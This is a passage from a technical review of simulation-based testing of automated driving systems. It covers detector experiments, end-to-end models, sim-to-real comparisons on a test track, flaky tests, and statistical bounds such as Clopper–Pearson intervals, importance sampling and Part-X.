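When Fremont and colleagues introduced Scenic in 2018, they used it to test the detector SqueezeDet on still images. They wrote Scenic programs that placed one to four cars on the roads of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 of the resulting images. They then compared its precision (the share of its boxes that match a car in the image) and recall (the share of cars in the images that it finds) in different conditions.

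| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed conditions | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights, the detector found about as many cars as in mixed conditions, but more than a quarter of its bounding boxes were wrong. In a driving system, such errors might lead to needless braking more often than to missed cars.

The researchers also tested whether difficult images improve training. They took 5,000 images from an existing dataset and replaced 250 with images in which one car partly hides another. On new images of this kind, precision rose from 62.8% to 68.9% and recall from 65.7% to 67.3%, averaged over eight training runs. Results on images like the originals hardly changed.

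The last experiment began with one failure, an image of a single car that the detector had labelled as three. The researchers wrote scenarios that each varied some features of this scene and kept the rest, then generated 150 images from each. Precision was 80.3% when the car's model and colour varied, but 50.5% when only the background varied. The errors therefore depended more on the car's model and colour than on the background. Further variations suggested that closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also mattered.

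They then replaced a tenth of the original training images and retrained the detector:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training on copies of the failed image made the detector worse, probably because it adapted too closely to that one picture. Training on images of many different close cars reduced the number of false boxes, but the share of cars the detector missed rose from 7.3% to 8.4%. The paper gives no spread for these figures, so the increase could be due to chance, but missing a car may be more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there.

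None of these experiments involved driving. In the journal paper's test with the crossing car, Fremont and colleagues used a driving program without perception, so they never measured whether the retrained detector would have prevented a collision.

### End-to-end driving models

Many recent driving models have no separate detector to test. These end-to-end models turn camera images directly into a planned path or a steering command. Testers can't substitute a perfect detector, so they have to judge the model by how it drives. The quality of the simulated images therefore matters more, because an unrealistic image could cause a failure that looks like bad driving.

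*SimScale* (2025) describes two alternatives to ordinary computer graphics. Reconstruction methods build a three-dimensional model of a scene from a recorded drive and render it from new positions. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Generative video models produce new images that fit a given map and boxes showing where the other road users are.

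A search in either kind of simulator can still vary the positions and movements of road users. *CriticalScenes* (2026) starts with reconstructions of ordinary drives and changes them into near-collisions. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) predicts several possible paths for each surrounding vehicle, picks dangerous but physically plausible ones, and generates matching camera images.

*CriticalScenes* also retrained two end-to-end driving models on its scenes to avoid the new collisions. It then tested them on NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark that puts driving models on a collision course in realistic images. SparseDrive's collision rate fell by 46.5% in relative terms, but UniAD improved only modestly. Scenes that expose a weakness in one model may therefore do little to improve another.

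Failures may not carry over between models either. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) searches for dangerous scenes using a substitute for the driving model that needs less computation, and notes that attacks on a substitute generally transfer only in part. A tester who searches this way still has to run each scene with the real model.

These simulators can also miss brief errors. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reconstructed 30 scenes from Waymo recordings and rendered two images per second, the rate the tested models were designed for. The images are half a second apart, so the simulation can't show an error that lasts a tenth of a second. A car moving at 13 metres per second travels 6.5 metres between images.

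Generated lidar data must also agree with the camera images. Zhou and colleagues mention early results suggesting that the video and point clouds from one system, Genesis, are consistent with each other, but broader validation of such models was still under way in 2025.

### Separating image artefacts from driving faults

A driving model that swerves in a reconstructed scene may have misjudged the traffic or reacted to a blurred patch that no real camera would record. A generated video can look convincing to people and still mislead a driving model, but *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* points out that researchers have mostly judged such video by its visual quality, not by its effect on planning.

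*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) measured this effect by running the same driving software with and without simulated sensor data. In the runs without it, the software skipped sensor processing and used perception results adapted from the real drive. Simulated traffic and vehicle motion were the same in both, so any extra drift from the real path with simulated sensor data had to come from the simulated images or the software's handling of them. After 50 clips, the researchers judged the drift small enough to use simulated images. But the clips showed only cars following or cutting in, over average distances of 110 and 180 metres, so the result may not hold for a half-hidden pedestrian.

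Running an object detector on the reconstructed images is a check that takes less work. *Instant NuRec* (2026) did this, and also compared a fast reconstruction method with a slower one in closed-loop driving. The closed-loop comparison used six 20-second runs in each of 140 scenes, or about 4.7 hours of driving. Such a comparison would not reveal artefacts that both methods produce.

Rendering is hardest when the car leaves the recorded path, because the cameras never saw the scene from its new position. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replayed the same drives in a generative and a reconstruction-based simulator and grouped the videos by how far the car was from the recorded path. The paper reports that four driving models ranked in the same order in both simulators, and calls this direct evidence that the generative simulator represents the real world faithfully.

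That claim is too strong. Three of the four were the same model with four, two and one cameras, and they ranked in that order, as most people would have guessed. Getting the same ranking also doesn't show that a model fails in the same scenes, which is what someone looking for counterexamples needs to know.

Paired tests can rule out some explanations for a failure. *Fail2Drive* (2026) changes one thing about a route in CARLA and compares driving on the original and changed routes, keeping the location and traffic the same. If a model drives well on the original but crashes on the changed route, the simulator's general appearance is probably not the cause, although the added object may still look wrong. *Cam2Sim* (2026) keeps the situation the same and changes the images, comparing a real drive past parked cars with the same drive in plain CARLA and in CARLA with Gaussian-splatting images.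 If a steering model leaves its path only in plain CARLA, the graphics are probably the cause.

*FlowSim* (Wu, 2026) avoids image artefacts by not generating images. The simulator predicts the internal values that the driving model would have computed from the next image, using the model's current values and a description of the road users' positions. In tests on recorded data, these predictions often reproduced the model's original behaviour better than simulated images did. However, the part of the model that processes images is run only on the real image at the start. If it would fail to recognise a pedestrian in a new position, FlowSim may still predict the values it would have computed if it had recognised the pedestrian.

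## Whether a failure in simulation is a failure on the road

An automated driving system may fail in simulation but handle the same situation safely on the road, which is a false alarm, or pass in simulation but fail on the road, which is a missed failure. False alarms waste effort because engineers look for a fault in the driving system when the fault is in the simulator. Missed failures are worse because the fault stays in the car and the simulated pass gives engineers a reason to believe it isn't there. They are also harder to discover, since engineers investigate failed runs and seldom recheck those that passed.

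To measure either error, researchers have to run the same concrete scenario in simulation and with a physical car and compare the verdicts, but few do. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only eight reported how often a system passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over, while 107 compared sensor data or the output of perception software. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), five practitioners at a long-established automotive company rated 12 open questions about testing. How to validate a simulator and manage its differences from the road came third, with 4.2 out of 5.

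### Seven scenarios on a test track

Fremont and colleagues made such a comparison with the right turn and the hesitating pedestrian. They simulated 1,294 concrete scenarios, about 2% of which failed, and then ran seven of the scenarios at GoMentum Station, the Californian test track that their simulator reproduced. The car was a 2018 Lincoln with a lidar and three cameras, and it ran the same version of Apollo as in the simulation. A motor and pulleys pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a small platform. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. Setup took eight people half a day, and the runs took them another half day.

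The table shows all 23 runs, judged by the same 2.5-metre specification as in simulation. The scenario names match the earlier list of seven, with F for simulated failures, M for passes close to failures and S for passes surrounded by other passes.

| Scenario | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
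| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs (62.5%) of scenarios that failed in simulation were unsafe, and one of those involved a collision. Fourteen of the 15 runs (93.3%) of scenarios that passed in simulation were safe.

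The distances in simulation and on the track matched less well than the verdicts. In M3, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one track run. In M2, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres across runs of the same scenario with the same day's equipment, and all of those runs passed.

A matching verdict doesn't prove that the same fault caused both failures. Fremont and colleagues traced the two unsafe runs of F1 to a missed detection and a planning error. They also diagnosed three more planning errors and one wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They didn't diagnose the simulated runs, so F1 and F2 may have failed in simulation for other reasons.

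### What eight and fifteen runs can settle

A confidence interval shows how far such percentages could be from the long-run rates. With the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson), the 95% intervals are:

| Result in simulation | Result on the track | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 5 of 8 unsafe | 24.5% to 91.5% |
| Pass | 14 of 15 safe | 68.1% to 99.8% |

The results are therefore about equally consistent with most simulated failures being false alarms and with nearly all of them being real. Of the scenarios the system passes in simulation, the share it fails on the track could be almost zero or almost a third.

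Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 23 runs as independent, and repeated runs of F1 mostly provide information about F1. Across all the runs, scenarios that failed in simulation were unsafe far more often than scenarios that passed, and chance alone would produce such a lopsided split less than 1% of the time. The evidence is much weaker when scenarios are counted instead of runs. Three of the seven scenarios were unsafe at least once, including both that had failed in simulation, but two scenarios picked at random would both be among those three one time in seven.

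The researchers also chose the scenarios by hand. They took both failures from one cluster because failures with long starting delays were harder to stage, and they chose three of the five passes for being close to failures. The 93.3% might therefore be too low for a typical pass. The two passes far from any failure were safe in every run, but five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 52%.

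Missed failures matter even if they are rare, because a search produces so many passes. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated scenarios failed and about 1,268 passed. If 62.5% of the failures are real, about 16 are real. If only one pass in 50 is wrong, there are about 25 more real failures, so most of the real failures would be in scenarios that passed in simulation.

### Measuring the distance between two drives

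Fremont and colleagues also compared whole drives on the track with their simulations. Someone had started the dummy by hand, so the delays on the track differed slightly from the planned ones. The researchers therefore simulated each run again five times, using the actual values from the recordings. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. Apollo also would not drive from the real starting position in simulation, so they had to move the simulated car a little.

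To put a number on the differences, they used the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two traces in space or time. For traces $x$ and $y$, it is

$$D(x,y)=\min_{r}\ \max\Big(\max_t |r(t)-t|,\ \ \max_t \lVert x(t)-y(r(t))\rVert\Big).$$

The function $r$ matches each moment of one trace with a moment of the other, without changing their order. Each matching has a largest time shift, in seconds, and a largest remaining gap, in metres. The larger of these two numbers is the matching's score. The Skorokhod distance is the lowest score over all matchings. (Strictly, these largest and lowest values are limits, since an exact maximum or minimum may not exist.)

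For example, if two cars take the same path at 5 metres per second and one is a second behind, they are always 5 metres apart. Shifting one car's trace by a second makes the two traces coincide, so their Skorokhod distance is at most 1. The researchers also used dynamic time warping (DTW), which matches moments in a similar way but averages the gaps, so one large gap hardly affects the result.

Accurate GPS recordings existed for four track runs. The paper labels one of them S3, although no scenario has that name.

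| Track run | Real and simulated: Skorokhod | Real and simulated: DTW | Between simulations: Skorokhod | Between simulations: DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 1.39 | 3.67 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 3.29 | 0.26 |

A bound on the Skorokhod distance would guarantee that some runs that pass in simulation also pass on the road. Suppose engineers could prove that the gap between car and pedestrian on the road always follows a trace within Skorokhod distance $\delta$ of the simulated one. At every moment, the real gap would then be at most $\delta$ metres smaller than a simulated gap from about the same time. Any simulated run with a robustness value above $\delta$ would therefore also pass on the road.

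Requirements with deadlines would also need a margin in time. If the car must slow down within 3 seconds of a pedestrian coming close, and $\delta$ is 1, the simulated car would have to slow down within 1 second, because the pedestrian's approach and the car's response could each shift by a second in opposite directions.

The measured distances were much too large to support such a guarantee. S2 had the highest robustness value of the seven scenarios in simulation, 3.45, so even a bound of 5 would not have given a guarantee for any of them. With that bound, the car would have to stay more than 7.5 metres from the pedestrian throughout a run, which would be an undemanding test. The figures in the table are also averages of four runs, not bounds, so another run could differ by more. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was good enough to produce similar drives, but not accurate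 enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

Better physics alone would not have solved the problem, because five simulations with identical settings differed by up to 3.67 on average, which is more than S2's margin.

### When the same test gives different results

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nothing has changed. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), Amini, Naseri and Nejati found that flaky tests are quite common in simulations of driver assistance. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the researchers found that between 1% and 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure, and discarded those tests.

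Discarding scenarios makes sense for building a training dataset, which was the purpose there. In a search for failures, it would remove those near the failure boundary, where the same scenario can fail in some runs and pass in others, as in the braking example.

Estimating the probability of failure by repeating the run takes many repeats. If three of ten repeats fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 7% to 65%. If 30 of 100 fail, it runs from 21% to 40%, but 100 runs at 320 seconds each take almost nine hours for a single point in the parameter space. Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, and a yes-or-no verdict leaves out that decision.

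Thinking in frequencies changes the meaning of a mismatch between simulation and road. M3 passed its one simulated run and failed one of three track runs. If M3 really fails a third of the time in both places, a single simulated run would still pass two times out of three, and the simulator would have made no mistake. In general, if a scenario fails with probability $p$ both in simulation and on the road, one run of each gives the same verdict with probability

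$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If a system fails a scenario with probability $p$ both in simulation and on the track, one independent run of each will have the same outcome with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is 50% at $p=0.5$ and 82% at $p=0.1$, so even a perfect simulator would often appear wrong near the failure boundary. Only repeated runs in both settings can distinguish chance disagreement from a real difference, and repeating track runs is expensive.

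Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that repeating a simulation also can't correct the simulator's systematic errors. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a thousand runs will all give the same wrong result.

*Simulator Ensembles* describes one proposed remedy, called digital siblings, which generates tests in two simulators and combines the results, on the theory that a verdict is more reliable when both agree. This should reduce errors specific to one simulator. But the 2026 review notes that nobody has shown that agreement between simulators means agreement with a physical car. Two simulators can miss the same failures. For example, if both give the driving system the exact position of every obstacle, neither will reveal any failure of perception.

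### Cheap and detailed simulators

Sorokin and colleagues measured how often results from two simulators agree by running 592 concrete scenarios in a simulator that needs little computation and in a more detailed one. For Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, the detailed simulator was CARLA, with simulated lidar and vehicle physics. The simpler one gave the system the obstacles' positions and moved the car by a simple formula. For the motion planner FrenetiX, the detailed simulator was BeamNG.tech, which models how the parts of a vehicle deform, and the simpler one was the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad.

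The verdicts from the two simulators matched in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all the matches were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. If that figure holds for each system separately, about 23% of Autoware Mini's scenarios failed in at least one simulator, and only one in 14 of those failed in both. On the same assumption, the share for FrenetiX was one in 23. A failure in one simulator was therefore a poor predictor of the result in the other.

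The paper isn't clear about which kind of disagreement was more common. According to its text, the simulators that take less compute missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but its footnote on precision and recall implies the opposite. The footnote also seems to swap the two systems, because its figures work out to 62% agreement for Autoware Mini and 78% for FrenetiX.

The paper's search tool, SimFusion, uses both simulators. A classifier trained on the paired runs predicts from the scenario parameters whether the two will agree. During the search, a scenario runs on the simulator that takes less compute if the classifier's score for agreement is above 0.8, and on the detailed one otherwise. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed.

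| Test | Search time | Cheap only | Detailed only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, emergency braking | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, lane change | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. Not all of them were dangerous, since ending more than 2 metres from the goal also counted as a failure for FrenetiX.

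Most of SimFusion's gain apparently came from mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to the classifier. In their control experiment, SimFusion's advantage over choosing between the simulators at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. The FrenetiX figure implies that random choice found about 36 failures per search, more than twice the 16 from detailed simulation alone.

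The comparison also makes SimFusion look a little faster than it was, because the search times leave out the extra runs that later confirmed its failures. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours. Including that time, spread over six searches, raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

The most important result for anyone who wants to use a pass as evidence is how often passes in the less detailed simulator became failures in the detailed one. SimFusion had not run these tests in the detailed simulator because they had already passed, so the researchers ran a sample of them there. In the emergency-braking test 20% failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. The paper doesn't give the sample sizes. The classifier had expected the simulators to agree on these scenarios, so passes chosen without a classifier could be even less reliable.

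Such losses are tolerable in a search for counterexamples, because the time saved goes into finding others. But a tester who counted those passes towards a safety case would be wrong about one in five or six of them. The problem is even clearer in the cut-in test, where six searches using only the less detailed simulator ran 3,675 tests without a confirmed failure. The detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests of the same situation.

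All of these figures come from simulation. The detailed simulator served as the reference, so a "confirmed" failure might still not occur on a real road.

### Both errors on one small car

Recent studies often test only in simulation. The paper on the benchmark *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results carry over directly to real cars. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did use a small physical vehicle in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. It drove around indoor tracks a few metres across while motion-capture cameras recorded its position.

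They tested a neural network that steered directly from camera images and a system that detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and then planned a path. Each system drove the same courses in up to four ways: in reality, in full simulation, in a real car receiving simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where virtual objects appeared in the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

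| Driving system and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacles in and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

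On an easier course with obstacles on the straights, every run succeeded, whatever the method.

Simulated tests of the camera system produced false alarms in one room and missed real failures in the other. A tester who concluded from the first room that the simulator overstated failures would have been wrong about the second. The false alarms probably came from the simulated images, because the real car failed in the same way when it received them. The network had trained only on real pictures of the first room. The researchers suspect that the tests missed failures in the unfamiliar second room because the simulator's unchanging background hid the visual difference that made the real car fail.

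For the lidar system, a further experiment showed that perception errors had caused the real failures. When the planner received the true positions of the obstacles instead of the sensor's estimates, all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded. The simulator did not reproduce these errors because it supplied ideal sensor data. The simulated car's left-turn radius was also about 45% too small for the same steering commands, but this mattered less. With perfect perception, its path was only 0.25 metres from the real one by a measure that compares the shapes of two paths.

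The samples are again small. If the lidar system failed equally often in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as four of eight against none of eight would happen about 8% of the time. A toy-sized car also has simpler sensors and slower dynamics than a real one, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of road vehicles. The explanation in terms of perception applies more readily to them, because it rests on an experiment that changed only the source of the obstacle positions.

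Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row. It needs a physical car and a space to drive in, so it can't replace a search over thousands of scenarios, but it could check the most interesting ones before track tests with a full-size car and a dummy.

### Trading one error for the other

A tester can miss fewer failures by requiring a larger margin in simulation than on the road. The 2026 review suggests doing this when missed failures have worse consequences, provided the tester also reports the extra false alarms.

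To catch M3 in the GoMentum tests, the tester would have to raise the simulated threshold from 2.5 metres to more than 5.85 metres. That would also turn M1, M2 and S1 into simulated failures, although all ten of their track runs were safe. Only S2 would still pass, by at most 10 centimetres.

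## What a search without failures shows

Suppose two teams test the same driving system on the right turn with the hesitating pedestrian. One draws 1,000 concrete scenarios from the scenario program, independently and at random. The other simulates 1,000 scenarios chosen by an optimiser, an active sampler that keeps searching for lower robustness values. Neither team finds a counterexample.

The team with the random samples can conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of the scenarios the program generates are failures. This bound follows from how the team drew the scenarios and requires no knowledge of the driving system. The optimiser's 1,000 runs don't support any such percentage. The optimiser searched for small distances and found none below 2.5 metres, but how strong this evidence is depends on whether the search was likely to reach any failures that exist.

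A search that finds no failures can be stronger evidence when it uses random sampling or when it uses an optimiser, depending on the problem. In the earlier example of a failure that needs five parameters in a particular fifth of their ranges, 1,000 random runs miss the failure 73% of the time. If the robustness value falls as each parameter enters the required range, an optimiser finds the failure within 21 runs, so a clean result from the optimiser would practically rule it out. But in the earlier example of a misleading robustness value, the optimiser moves towards starting delays near 8 seconds, although the failures are around 13. If the failures fill 2% of the space, and the optimiser begins with 50 random runs and spends the other 950 near 8 seconds, it misses them 36% of the time, while 1,000 random runs would miss them about once in 600 million attempts.

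In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) call it an open question what to conclude when a search uses up its budget without finding a violation. Falsification tools are fast because they concentrate their samples, but this also makes a search that finds no violations hard to interpret.

### The bound for independent runs

If a share $p$ of the program's scenarios fail, $N$ independent runs are all safe with probability $(1-p)^N$. The tester picks a small number $\delta$, such as 5%, and rules out every value of $p$ for which a clean series would have had a smaller chance than that. The largest value left solves $(1-p)^N=\delta$, so

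$$p \le 1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

| Clean runs | Limit on $p$ at 95% confidence | Limit on $p$ at 99.9% confidence | Time at 30 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 2.3% | 2.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% | 8.3 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.069% | 3.5 days |
| 69,075 | 0.0043% | 0.010% | 24 days |

A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many runs. At 320 seconds each, the runs in the last row would take 256 days on one simulator, although independent runs are easy to divide among several simulators.

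The 95% describes the method, not this particular driving system. If 1% of the scenarios led to failure, fewer than one in 20 series of 300 runs would have no failures. This doesn't mean that $p$ has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what the tester believed before the test.

The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. A team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually get 300 clean runs in a row. If 1% of scenarios fail, this takes about 1,940 runs on average. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) fixes the number beforehand to avoid such problems. In one test, a simulated drone flew along a wall 1,752 times without a violation. The paper reports that the drone meets its requirements with a probability of at least 99.61%, at 99.9% confidence, which is what the formula gives.

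The formula holds only if every run has the same chance of hitting a failure, whatever happened in earlier runs. An optimiser breaks this condition because hundreds of its runs may be nearly identical once it settles in a safe part of the space. Grids and Halton sequences also break it because their points are not independent.

A tester who wants both an active search and a limit on the failure rate can reserve some runs for random sampling and apply the formula to those alone. The 50 random runs at the start of the optimiser's search give a limit of 5.8%. If a fifth of the search's 1,000 runs are random, as in Yang and colleagues' method, the limit is 1.5%.

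### Importance sampling

Uneven sampling can still give an estimate if the tester knows how likely the sampler was to choose each scenario. Suppose a sampler draws half of its starting delays from the last second of the range, 14 to 15 seconds, and spreads the other half evenly over 7 to 14 seconds. The scenario program gives that last second a probability of only one eighth. A failure there should therefore count as $\tfrac{1}{8}\div\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{4}$ of a failure, and one elsewhere as $\tfrac{7}{8}\div\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{7}{4}$. If 1,000 runs include 100 failures in the last second and two elsewhere, the estimate is

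$$\frac{100\times\tfrac14+2\times\tfrac74}{1000}=2.85\%,$$

although 10.2% of the runs failed. This method is importance sampling. In general,

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x_i\ \text{fails}}\frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $p_0$ is the program's probability density and $q$ is the sampler's.

If no run fails, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic to use on its own, but the tester can still set an upper limit on the failure probability. Let $w$ be the largest weight, here $\tfrac{7}{4}$. A failure region with probability $p$ under the program has probability at least $p/w$ under the sampler, so 1,000 clean runs give $p\le w\,(1-\delta^{1/N})$, or 0.52% at 95% confidence. Plain random sampling would give a tighter limit of 0.30%. If the sampler never visits some part of the space, $w$ is infinite and there is no limit.

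Importance sampling is most useful when failures are so rare that random runs hardly ever produce one. Random sampling needs roughly 10 million runs to estimate a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10%, which would take nine and a half years at 30 seconds per run.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to motorway driving. They trained neural networks to imitate human drivers from recordings of a Californian motorway, and simulated the ego vehicle among five such drivers on a 2-kilometre stretch. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. They used the cross-entropy method to learn a distribution that produced dangerous runs more often, then froze it, drew new runs from it and weighted the results. The table shows their estimates, with standard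 errors, for a driving program that used lidar.

| Method | Runs for the estimate | Below 0.14 s, per million runs | Below 0.20 s, per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Random sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Random sampling would need about two and a half times as many runs to match the precision of importance sampling for the rarer event, but importance sampling gave no gain for the more common one. O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling.

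These comparisons leave out the runs used to learn the distribution, which for this program took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. With the same total of 600,000 runs, random sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million for the rarer event, half that of importance sampling. Importance sampling did better on a second driving program, which used camera images. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and the standard error for the rarest event was 60% lower than with the same number of random runs. It is still lower than with random sampling when the learning runs are counted.

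Any such estimate also depends on the assumed traffic. The driver models came from a single stretch of motorway, and the researchers chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. They acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that someone can estimate how real traffic behaves.

### Guarantees that need smoothness

Random samples can make a failure region unlikely but can never exclude a small one. A guarantee for every point requires an assumption about what happens between the tested points. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the robustness value $\rho$ can change:

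$$|\rho(x)-\rho(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

If every point in the space is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a tested point, the robustness value can't fall below the lowest tested value minus $L\varepsilon$ anywhere in the space. So if the lowest tested value is greater than $L\varepsilon$, the space contains no failures. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts such violation-free guarantees with probabilistic ones, which permit a small share of violations.

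The difficulty is the number of tests. Suppose that changing every parameter by up to a tenth of its range changes the smallest distance to the pedestrian by at most 1 metre. A tester can cut each range into five equal parts and simulate the centre of every cell, so that every point is within a tenth of a range of a centre in each parameter. If the smallest distance is more than 1 metre in every run, the whole space is safe. This takes 125 runs with three parameters and 9,765,625 with ten, the same as the 99-year grid. If the smallest distance in some runs is only a little over half a metre, each range needs ten parts, which makes 1,000 runs or 10 billion. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives a general limit on the number of points, $(2D/\varepsilon)^d$, where $D$ measures the size of the space and $d$ is the number of parameters.

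Nobody knows $L$ for a driving system, either. The steepest change seen in tests so far gives only a lower bound on $L$. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) estimates $L$ from data, but the estimate holds only with a certain probability, so the guarantee is probabilistic again.

Perception errors can also make $L$ very large. In the emergency-braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, the robustness value fell from 7.67 to −24.60 when the missed car was at 40 metres instead of 45, which is about 6.5 per metre. At that rate, the safe run at 45 metres rules out failures within at most 1.2 metres on either side.

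An ordering from easy to hard can replace smoothness, as with the fastest, nearest corner of a cell in the braking example. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) states that the driving software has to be "rational" for this to work, meaning that if it passes a hard case, it also passes all the easier ones. But the paper's test results include irrational safety failures, so a tester can't assume that the software is rational.

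### Part-X

Part-X is a search algorithm that makes a weaker smoothness assumption and produces an estimate for the whole space, even when it finds no failure. It works on a box-shaped parameter space as follows:

1. Cut the space into smaller boxes.
2. Simulate some points in each box, first spread out by Latin hypercube sampling and then chosen by Bayesian optimisation to look for low robustness values.
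3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each box, and use it to estimate how low and how high the robustness value could go there.
4. Label the box safe if even the low estimate is above zero, or failing if even the high estimate is below zero. Otherwise, cut it again.
5. Keep testing the labelled boxes occasionally, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.

The search ends when every box has a label or is too small to cut, or when the budget runs out. It produces a map of the boxes and an estimate of the share of the space that fails. Part-X can also process points that another tool has chosen, without adding any of its own. The team with the optimiser could therefore feed in its 1,000 runs and see how much of the space remains undecided.

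Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the volume that the algorithm labels wrongly. They assume that the space and the robustness value are bounded, and that the robustness value is smooth within each of a set of regions, though it may jump between them. They also assume that the settings that control the smoothness and variance of the Gaussian process are known, and that the first points in a box produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check of how well it predicts points left out of the fitting. Finally, they treat the system as deterministic, which Apollo was not.

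The fourth assumption is doubtful in practice, since a tester has to estimate those settings from the same few runs. The proved limits can also be very weak. With 100 points in each of 20 safe boxes and $\delta$ at 5%, the guaranteed probability that the mislabelled volume stays within its limit is at most 6%. This is a worst case, and the labels may be far more reliable. The main theorems also assume that the mislabelled volume is within a tolerance, and the paper treats the probability of that separately. The experiments used standard mathematical test functions and a model of an F-16 aircraft, so they don't show how well Part-X works on a driving system with perception software.

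### Combining proofs with tests

The methods described so far treat the driving system as a black box. ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues first posted in November 2025, divides the system into components and gives each one a contract stating what it guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The tester can support a contract with simulations or a mathematical proof, or simply assume it, and the tool calculates a lower bound for the whole system.

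In their emergency-braking example, the ego vehicle drives behind another car at up to 5.4 metres per second and must stay more than 5 metres away. A radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance, and the software uses the middle one of the three values. The researchers assumed four guarantees:

- The radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide.
- The laser is accurate to 0.1 metres if there is no rain or snow.
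- The speedometer is always right.
- Full braking slows the car by 0.9 metres per second in each time step, with a probability of at least 99%.

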